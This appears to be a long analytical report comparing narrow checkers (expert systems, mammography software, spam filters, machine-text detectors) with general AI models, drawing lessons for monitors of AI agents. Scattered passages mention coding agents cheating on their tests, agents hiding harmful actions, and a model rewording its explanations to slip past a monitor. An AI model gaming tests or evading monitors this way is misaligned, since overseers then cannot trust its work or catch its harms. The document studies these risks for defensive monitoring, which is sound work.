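Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to follow up a group of commercial systems catalogued in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Gill's analysis suggests that the most important factors were users not accepting the systems, companies failing to keep the developers, a poor transition from development to maintenance, and changes in the organisation's priorities, and that technical or economic failure was not the usual cause.

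This matters for whether narrow monitors can keep pace, because these programs lost ground as the business changed, even though no general AI system was competing with them in 1992. The survey relied on what companies could recall and were willing to tell, and managers may prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than a program they had paid for. Still, Gill's account fits DEC's difficult year with XCON well, and XCON was one of the successful programs.

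### DXplain against general language models

A few expert systems have lasted long enough to compete directly with language models. One is DXplain, which computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital developed in 1984. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and the program ranks possible diagnoses using thousands of disease profiles, clinical findings and data points, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Diagnostic Decision Support Systems More Effective at Diagnosing Disease* (2025). Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues gave 36 patient cases to DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini, with and without the laboratory results (*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, 2025). A system scored a hit if it listed the correct diagnosis. The percentages are from Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis*, and the numbers in brackets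 are the corresponding numbers of cases.

| System | Hits with laboratory data | Hits without laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% (26) | 56% (20) |
| ChatGPT | 64% (23) | 42% (15) |
| Gemini | 58% (21) | 39% (14) |

DXplain led ChatGPT by three cases with the laboratory data and by five without. A hit rate of around 65% on 36 cases has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the first lead could easily be chance. The second is more suggestive, especially as all the systems had the same cases. The researchers work for the institution that built DXplain, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even so, a program begun in 1984 was at least level with two general models four decades later.

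General models have since scored higher, though on a different test. A study published in April 2026 gave 21 language models 29 standardised cases in stages, and medical students marked the answers at every stage against a medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind both studies, reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses to test.

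The 90% is not comparable with DXplain's 72%, because the two studies used different cases and scoring, and the later one tested only general models. The weakness at the earlier step fits the first study, in which DXplain's lead was larger when the laboratory results were missing. A program that goes through its disease profiles one by one has an advantage when many diseases are still possible. Yu and colleagues made a similar point about MYCIN, which retained a rare disease once somebody had added it. The later test ran between January and December 2025 and included no models released in 2026, so this advantage may already be smaller or gone.

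Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* mentions preliminary work suggesting that a language model could extract the findings from a doctor's notes and pass them to a program like DXplain. This would remove much of the typing that made MYCIN awkward to use.

### Where hand-written rules last

Many expert systems are now commonplace in maintenance, repair and automated customer support, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases New Recordings and Personal Stories with AI Expert Systems Pioneers*. These jobs are easier for a program than choosing a treatment for meningitis. MYCIN also contained a smaller check, which compared each proposed drug with the patient's age, liver disease and pregnancy. A drug-interaction alert is a similar check that warns the prescriber when two drugs on a patient's list may be dangerous together.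 It needs only the list and a table of dangerous pairs, and the doctor still makes the decision.

Such a simple rule causes false alarms. If a pair of drugs is dangerous only at high doses and the table doesn't include doses, the alert will also appear for every harmless low-dose prescription. Prescribers then override it, and the share of alerts they override is called the override rate. A high override rate suggests a problem, but it doesn't show how well the alerts still protect patients. Suppose that 5 alerts in 100 call for a change of prescription. A careful doctor who reads them all will override 95, and a tired one who dismisses everything will override 100. Their override rates are close, but only the careful doctor avoids the five dangerous prescriptions.

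Hand-written rules last when their subject changes slowly and someone is paid to maintain them. With enough money, they can also keep up with a subject that changes fast, as they did at DEC, where XCON's savings justified a permanent staff. The developer of an AI monitor would find that budget harder to justify, because a good rule's benefit is preventing an accident that nobody then sees, and each new model can make many of the rules outdated at once.

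## Computer readers of mammograms

The first software for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer, looked for features that its designers had chosen. It spread through most American screening without any clear benefit, even though tumours look much the same from one decade to the next. This suggests that hand-written rules can do poorly even when their subject changes slowly. Later software that learned from examples has done much better.

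### Triangles and asterisks

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. This kind of software, which radiologists call computer-aided detection, marks suspicious places on the image for a radiologist to judge, but doesn't itself decide whether a woman has cancer.

*Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how the system worked. A technician scanned the film, and the software searched the scan for two signs of cancer. One was microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that show up as bright dots. The software put a triangle on any group of three or more dots within an area about 2.5 mm wide. The other was a mass, a larger bright patch whose outline the software traced from changes in brightness. Thin bright spokes radiating from a centre suggested that cancer was more likely, and the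 software put an asterisk on any mass or group of spokes that met its criteria. A neural network trained on hundreds of mammograms helped to weigh these features, so the system was not purely a set of rules, although people had decided what it should look for.

The radiologist read the film first and then checked the computer's marks on a screen. R2's chairman told Hardin that radiologists missed about 20% of detectable cancers and that the system could find about 80% of those.

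These figures closely match those in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000), which examined 427 earlier mammograms of women in whom screening had since found cancer. Panels of radiologists, reading them blind, judged that 115 should have led to a recall, where the woman is asked back for more tests. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%. This shows only that the marks were in the right place, and a radiologist would still have had to act on them.

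Freer and Ulissey tested a computer aid on 12,860 women in ordinary screening. A radiologist read each mammogram without the aid's marks, then immediately read it again with them. According to CancerNetwork, the radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 8 more with the marks. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer, which seems acceptable. However, some of the gain may have come from looking twice, and radiologists who know they will get a second look may take less care over the first.

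### What happened in ordinary practice

American registries link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses, so researchers could check these promises against outcomes. The first large comparison, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 centres in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted ImageChecker during that time, and the table compares their results before and after. Another comparison, published in 2015, covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 of which radiologists had read with a computer aid.

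| | 1998–2002, before | 1998–2002, after | 2003–2009, without aid | 2003–2009, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven centres, biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in the true positive rate could easily be chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the aid were of women with cancer. The rise in false alarms was far too large to be chance. Across all 43 centres, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists, the AUROC was 0.871 with the aid and 0.919 without it.

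The poor results may partly reflect radiologists still getting used to the software, since the extra false alarms did shrink. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, summarised by NEJM Clinician, centres that adopted an aid saw their false positive rate rise by only half a percentage point, but their true positive rate didn't improve. In the 2003–2009 data, leaving out each radiologist's first year with the aid made no difference to the results.

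In the same data, 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the aid had a true positive rate of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They are a subgroup, and nobody assigned the mammograms at random, so they may have used the aid on harder cases. Still, the lower rate with the aid is hard to reconcile with a 20% gain.

The software still spread. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software's use. By 2012 radiologists were using it on 83% of the screening mammograms in these registries, and it was costing the country more than $400 million a year.

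### Why the marks did not help

Screening finds only four or five cancers per 1,000 women, so false alarms can far outnumber true ones, as they can with AI monitors. Even if the aid helped radiologists find 20% more cancers, that would be only about one more per 1,000 women, and the software would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. Radiologists soon learn that almost all marks are false and may then dismiss a real one, much as prescribers override drug alerts.

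Radiologists who take the marks seriously can end up recalling more healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including those of 31 women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but also marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With the marks, the radiologists recalled 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, and 24% of the cases without cancer instead of 17%.

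The marks made the radiologists more likely to recall any woman, but hardly any better at telling who had cancer. With or without the marks, the odds of a recall were about 2.3 times as high for a woman with cancer as for a woman without. The radiologists could have detected more cancers, with more false alarms, without any software by recalling more women.

Missing marks can also mislead radiologists, who may take an unmarked area to be clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without prompts from newer AI software. The readers' median true positive rate on cancers the software missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them.

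In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a real product would have, so the effect in a clinic is probably smaller. Physicians in a further experiment did about equally badly when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so over-reliance is not limited to advice from machines.

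A checker's accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work with a person. The same is true of an AI monitor whose alarms go to human reviewers, especially if the reviewers also read the logs it doesn't flag.

### Software that learns what to look for

The newer software is trained on labelled examples instead of being given a list of features. One such product is Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network. Training adjusts the pattern detectors in this kind of image classifier, so its designers don't have to specify that three bright dots close together matter.

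A Swedish trial tested this software in a national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other group, the software first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the scan if the risk was low or intermediate, and two read it if the risk was high. The software also marked suspicious areas.

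*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier test that suggested this was safe. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and using a single reader for scores of 1 to 7 missed none of the cancers that screening had found. The Swedish trial went further and sent about 90% of scans to one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women measured a 44% cut in reading workload.

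The true positive rate was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Both rates are lower than the American ones, partly because Swedish radiologists recall far fewer women and the trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening instead of one. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the software would not make such cancers more than 20% more common, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

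The improvement in the true positive rate needs careful interpretation because of how the rate was defined. In the trial, it was the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or between screenings. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. In groups of about 53,000, that is roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Reassuringly, the improvement was in invasive cancers, whereas the older aids had mostly found more cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are less dangerous.

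The Swedish trial counted what radiologists and software found together, so its results already include the effect of any over-reliance. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the software's own accuracy and how much from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a relevant trial in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were close enough to those of two radiologists to count as no worse. The benefit also appeared in routine screening of 463,094 women in Germany, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with slightly fewer recalls when AI was used.

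### General models on the same images

General multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can now read mammograms too. Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, gave scans of 179 women to three radiologists and to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark. The models read each scan twice, once alone and once with a map of the lesion's exact location. The table gives each group's range of scores on ordinary mammograms.

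| Task | Radiologists | General models | General models shown the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to biopsy (accuracy) | 85–90% | 64–71% | 61–75% |
| Telling cancer from harmless lesions (AUROC) | 0.81–0.88 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.87 |

The best models matched the radiologists on the second task, but only after a person had found and outlined the lesion, which is much of the work in screening. The outlines could also make results worse. When Gemini had them, it recommended a biopsy for 214 of 215 breasts, so it caught every case that needed one but was useless for ruling out unnecessary biopsies.

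This test included no specialised screening software, so the comparison has to be indirect. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which specialised software had an AUROC of 0.87 in reader experiments, against 0.81 for radiologists. The software's lead disappeared when it was compared with radiologists' original readings in real screening, which is another reason to distrust laboratory results. But software that only matches radiologists is still well ahead of the general models when they worked without help. As of early 2026, general models do not seem to have caught up with specialised software.

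Image detail is one likely reason for the specialised readers' lead. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which describes a model built for breast images, uses scans of 1,520 by 912 pixels. It contrasts this with broader image models, which shrink each picture to between 224 and 512 pixels a side and so lose the microcalcifications. Abbasian Ardakani and colleagues likewise supplied compressed copies instead of the original files. A developer could fix this without making the model any narrower, so the lead may not last. Training on patient records closed the gap with specialised networks in that field.

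### The same job with a new method

Narrow software stayed in use in breast screening because the task remained the same while developers replaced the method. Hospitals also tested each generation in real use, against records of who was later found to have cancer. Without those records, the best evidence would have been the early experiments, which were wrong about the first generation. Tumours that everyone misses usually grow until somebody diagnoses them and then show up in a registry as misses, unlike harmful actions that an AI agent has managed to hide.

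Tumours also don't adapt to the reader, so a kind of cancer that the software is bad at spotting does not become more common as a result. The Swedish trial's 80.5% should therefore stay fairly accurate until the scanners or the patients change.

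## Spam filters against senders who adapt

Since the 1990s, senders of spam (unwanted bulk email) have changed their messages when filters started to block them. This probably makes spam filtering the longest-running contest between narrow checkers and an adaptive opponent. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, found continual change in 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013. Filters have stayed useful because their developers kept changing them too.

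### From rules to word counts

In many early filters, users wrote their own rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that users had to keep adjusting the rules as junk mail changed. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules before giving up. He reports in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

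SpamAssassin, a free filter, gives each rule a score and adds up the scores of the rules a message triggers. By default, a total of 5 counts as spam. Its developers set the scores to produce about one false positive in 2,500 ordinary messages. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes how about 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million messages, and a program then calculated the best scores from them. People chose the clues and a program combined them, which is the division of labour that Dawes recommended for clinical prediction.

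Sahami and colleagues let a program learn from the words as well. Their filter used the 500 most informative features, chosen from a message's words, about 35 phrases such as "FREE!" and about 20 other facts, such as whether it arrived at night. On saved mail it caught 98.3% of the junk with no false positives. They then trained a filter on a year of one user's mail and tested it on all the mail that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 ordinary ones, one of which was spam that somebody had forwarded to the user with a comment.

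Graham's version was simpler and did better, though it was tested only on his own mail. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ordinary messages, then classified each new message by its 15 most telling words. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. It also picked up clues Graham had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text.

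### The Bayes calculation

Both filters use a method called naive Bayes. It starts with the odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

odds after = odds before × P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | ordinary) × P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | ordinary) × …

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words are independent within each kind of mail. That assumption is false, since "free" and "money" often appear together, but the filters still work reasonably well.

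Suppose a message is equally likely to be spam or ordinary mail, and it contains a word found in 20% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail. The odds that it is spam rise from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%. If the message also contains a word that is ten times as common in ordinary mail as in spam, the odds fall to 2:1, or about 67%. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90%, so adding the second word would get the same sales pitch through.

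This is why spammers added ordinary words to their messages and disguised the incriminating ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in naive Bayes into a sum of weights, so it closely resembles the formulas that Meehl reviewed, except that a spammer can rewrite most of its inputs.

Graham expected his filter to cope because it kept learning. A deliberate misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, since hardly anyone uses it in ordinary mail. He also wanted each user to have a personal filter, trained with a "delete-as-spam" button. The words that make mail look innocent would then differ from person to person, so a sender could not easily guess them. For Graham, one such word was "Lisp", a programming language.

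### A game with costs on both sides

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest between spammers and filters as a game. They argued that methods for handling gradual change in data were not enough, because spam changes in response to the filter.

In the experiments, the sender gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 unit for each word added or replaced. The sender finds the smallest number of word changes that would get a message past a naive Bayes filter, and makes them if there are fewer than 20. The filter loses 1 unit for each spam message it misses and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each ordinary message it blocks.

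The filter then adapts by working out, for each message that looks ordinary, which spam messages the sender would have altered to produce it. The more common those originals are in total, the more the filter raises its estimate that the message is spam. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking an ordinary message was 10 units.

| What the sender does | Missed by the original filter | Missed by the adapted filter |
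|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither the original filter nor the adapted one blocked more than 2 of the 2,412 ordinary messages. When senders added words to their spam, the original filter's true positive rate fell from 80% to zero, and adapting the filter restored it. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective against the original filter, but the adapted filter recovered only part of that loss.

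These recoveries assume, generously, that each side knows the other's costs and that the sender does not expect the filter to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the game never settled. Senders overused innocent-looking words until those words became suspicious, then dropped them until they looked innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that such filters would always need regular human help.

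A filter can succeed without catching all spam if it makes spam unprofitable. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best, so spam is profitable only because sending it costs almost nothing. A sender who weakens the sales pitch to get past a filter will get even fewer replies.

### How fast an unrenewed filter decays

The clearest measurements come from text messages. *SpamDam* (2024) trained filters of the same design on spam dated up to 2012, 2015 or 2018, then tested them on later spam. The table gives their true positive rates on messages from the first quarter of each year.

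| Training data up to | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 78% | 60% | 83% | 71% | 78% |
| 2015 | 68% | 52% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| 2018 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The 2012 filter had caught 99% of the spam in a test on messages from its own collection, but it caught far less of the later spam. Age can't fully explain the drop, because the 2015 filter was newer and did worse. The two older filters were trained on public research collections, while all the later spam came from screenshots that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo, in dozens of languages, so some of the drop must come from this change of source. The 2018 filter, whose training data included spam from the same two sites, performed almost as well after four years.

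The 2018 filter's results probably overstate its accuracy, however. All the ordinary messages in its training data came from the two older collections, so it could have learned to treat anything recent as spam. A filter trained on a similar mixture wrongly flagged 71% of the ordinary messages in a test that included everyday tweets. Adding such tweets to its training data cut this to 0.7%, and the filter caught 96% of spam. A filter that isn't updated can eventually miss a quarter or more of spam, but the experiment doesn't show how many years that takes.

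Old filters keep some value partly because not all spam changes. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a mixture of constant themes, seasonal ones such as Christmas, and sudden fashions such as the "Nigerian money" scam. A filter that nobody updates will still recognise the constant themes.

### Learning from billions of users

Large email providers now train their filters centrally on reports from all their users. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If one in a thousand of them reported one message a day, Google would receive 3 million labelled examples daily, three times as many as SpamAssassin's volunteers sorted by hand.

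Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money) (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*). In 2024 Google added a large language model trained on such messages. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits this model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports each day. The two blocking rates must be measured differently, since a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 20% more of the same mail. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier, although users can't report scams they haven't noticed.

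Filters that learn from public reports are vulnerable because spammers can submit reports too. In one *SpamDam* experiment, 1% of the spam examples were false reports, which were harmless messages with a well-known brand name added. The retrained filter flagged up to 54% of harmless messages containing that name, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Spam written by language models

Senders also use language models. Researchers at Columbia, Chicago and the security company Barracuda applied detectors of machine-written text to malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to get money. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author as saying that attackers mainly use the models to correct their English and have not changed their strategies.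 The sample excluded emails that got past Barracuda, so it may miss cleverer uses.

The larger change may be the lower cost of writing to people individually. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. Recipients clicked on 3.9% of the generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by a language model and 24.2% of those personalised by a person. The model's emails cost about $0.03 each. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated emails and emails by human experts both had a click rate of 54%, and automation made large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. In Dalvi's game, language models have made it much cheaper for the sender to change a message.

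General models can also act as the filter. The same paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. But 381 emails are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if nearly all of them had been harmless, a true rate of 0.8%, which is 20 times SpamAssassin's target, could have produced no false positives.

General models have more trouble deciding what counts as spam. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving them examples. Both were good at detecting phishing but struggled to separate spam from valid mail. That distinction depends partly on the user, since some people want newsletters that others consider spam, and a filter trained on a user's own choices has information that the general model lacks. In *SpamDam*'s comparison on 200 text messages,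 a small specialised model caught 98% of the spam with 4% false positives, while GPT-4 caught 90% with 11% false positives. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model might close that gap.

### Plentiful labels and cheap misses

Spam is so common that a filter's false alarms are few compared with the spam it catches. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Lynam, 2007) contains all 75,419 messages that reached one server in three months, of which 50,199 were spam. At SpamAssassin's target false-alarm rate, about ten of the 25,220 ordinary messages would be flagged as spam. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, an AI monitor with the same rate would raise more false alarms than real ones.

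Most spam also reaches somebody who recognises it and can report it at once. Users can recognise and report some misbehaviour by AI models too. If a coding agent often cheats on its tests, many users will notice, and the developer can collect their complaints and retrain a monitor within days. Rare and serious misbehaviour provides few examples to train on, especially if the model hides it.

An AI monitor can therefore be retrained quickly, but there may be no new labelled examples to train it on. Researchers have built spam filter tests for this situation. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes an idealised test in which the filter is told after each message whether it was spam, and another in which it is told later. Lynam's collection includes a version in which this feedback stops after the first 10,000 messages. A monitor for serious misbehaviour is in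 a worse position, because it may start with no genuine examples. Developers can create artificial ones, but only of behaviour they have already imagined.

The need for disguise may also limit an untrusted model less than it limits a spammer. A spammer has to leave enough of the sales pitch for the reader to respond to, but a model can reword its explanation of a harmful action without making the action less effective. The model would face a similar tradeoff only if the monitor judged the action itself and disguising the action made it less effective.

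The biggest difference between filtering spam and monitoring an AI agent is how much harm a miss can do. Dalvi and colleagues could set the penalty for a missed spam message at a tenth of the penalty for a false alarm, or less, because a user can just delete the spam. One missed action by an AI agent could do lasting damage. Phishing aimed at particular people poses a similar problem for email filters. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda that such messages make up only 0.1% of phishing emails but are linked to 66% of data breaches. A filter could miss them all and still catch 99.9% of phishing. Czybik and colleagues don't expect better detection to be enough, and recommend technical safeguards that limit the harm when somebody clicks.

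## Detectors of machine-written text

Teachers, editors and websites use small specialised programs to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Every advance in general models changes the writing these detectors have to recognise, so if growing general ability defeats narrow checkers, detectors should be among the first to fail. In 2023 many researchers expected them to. The best detectors still make few mistakes on ordinary output from current models, but their makers have had to keep retraining them, and in 2026 the strongest general models became equally good at detecting machine-written text.

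### Predictable words and paired texts

One kind of detector uses its own language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is. Language models write by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the more likely ones. People pick unlikely words more often, so a text with few of them is more likely to come from a machine. The research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero, a commercial detector, as using both how unpredictable the words are on average and how much that varies across the text.

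DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to them and to the original. Almost any change tends to make a model's own text less probable, whereas changes to a person's text can raise or lower its probability. Methods like this need no labelled examples, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that they work best with access to the model that wrote the text.

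The other kind is a classifier trained on labelled texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes two techniques behind one such product. A language model writes a "mirror" of each human text, similar in subject and length, so the classifier can't succeed just by learning which subjects machines write about. The developers then look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

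OpenAI's early classifier was much worse. In OpenAI's own tests, it flagged 26% of machine-written texts and 9% of human-written ones, according to the law firm Foley. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were machine-written, it would flag 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. OpenAI released the classifier in 2023 and withdrew it the same year.

### A ceiling for any detector

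Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better detectors would not solve the problem. Their argument uses TV, the total variation distance from Xu's formula for data leaks, this time between machine text and human text. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the same fact as Xu's, which here means that the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible curve therefore starts at a true positive rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting its area from 1 gives the formula.

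If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.875, and it can catch at most 51% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If TV is 0.2, those limits fall to 0.68 and 21%. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

As with Xu's leaks, a more capable detector cannot exceed this ceiling, but more evidence can raise it. A developer can deliberately raise TV by making a model favour certain words in a secret pattern, called a watermark, but this doesn't help detect text from models without a watermark.

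The prediction that detection would keep getting harder also assumes that more advanced models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption on small networks that learned artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make total variation distance (TV) measurable for GPT-2, they sorted its vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew.

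This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because GPT-2 learned only to continue text as the people who wrote it would have. Developers now also train models to be clear, helpful and agreeable, which can give them a recognisable style that has little to do with how capable they are. A more capable model may be better at imitating a person, but its ordinary style may be no closer to a person's.

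### More text gives more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a month later that the ceiling applies to a single sample. A detector that has n independent texts from the same source can judge them together, and what then matters is the TV between whole sets of n texts:

TV for n texts ≈ 1 − e^(−n·I)

The Chernoff information, I, measures how different the two distributions are and is above zero whenever they differ. As n grows, TV approaches 1, which raises the ceiling on the AUROC.

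Suppose that 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and that the two are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2, and a detector that flags every text with the phrase catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. If the detector instead has 100 texts from each author and flags authors who use the phrase in more than half of them, it catches about 97% of the machines and wrongly flags about 2% of the people.

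In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of texts a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. If TV halves, the detector needs about four times as many texts. A longer text also provides more evidence, although the evidence from its sentences partly overlaps.

How useful this reply is depends on how many samples the task provides. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot may have hundreds of posts to check, while a teacher may have one essay. A monitor for an AI agent could detect a faint habit that runs through thousands of actions, but it has only one sample when the harm comes from a single action.

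### Experienced readers and commercial programs

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge English non-fiction articles. Journalists wrote half of the articles, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they felt confident. The five who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. Those five read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote misclassified one.

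The five experts had no training for the task, but they had learned from experience that models overuse words such as "crucial" and tend to write vaguely optimistic endings. That knowledge could become outdated as models change, so the fourth round used o1-pro, a newly released model. One expert, who had caught at least 26 of the 30 machine-written articles in each earlier round, caught only 5 because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four still caught at least 27 each, so the accuracy of the group's vote barely fell.

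Programs varied just as much. GPTZero caught 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and 77% of those by o1-pro. Binoculars, which works from word probabilities, caught 97% of GPT-4o's and 10% of o1-pro's at its strictest setting. Pangram caught every article by both models. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o who had written each article, it caught all of its own and 57% of o1-pro's.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is a larger comparison of detectors. It uses 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and matching passages written by four models from 2025. The fourth detector in the table is RoBERTa, a free classifier that its developers trained on GPT-2's output. The ranges cover the writing models and, for AUROC, also the kinds of text.

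| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.998–1.00 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.96–1.00 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 0.98–1.00 |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.40–0.78 |

The error rates use the midpoint of each detector's scale as the threshold, which suits some detectors better than others. Originality.ai ranked the passages almost perfectly, and it missed less than 5% of the machine-written ones once Jabarian and Imas tuned its threshold to each kind of text.

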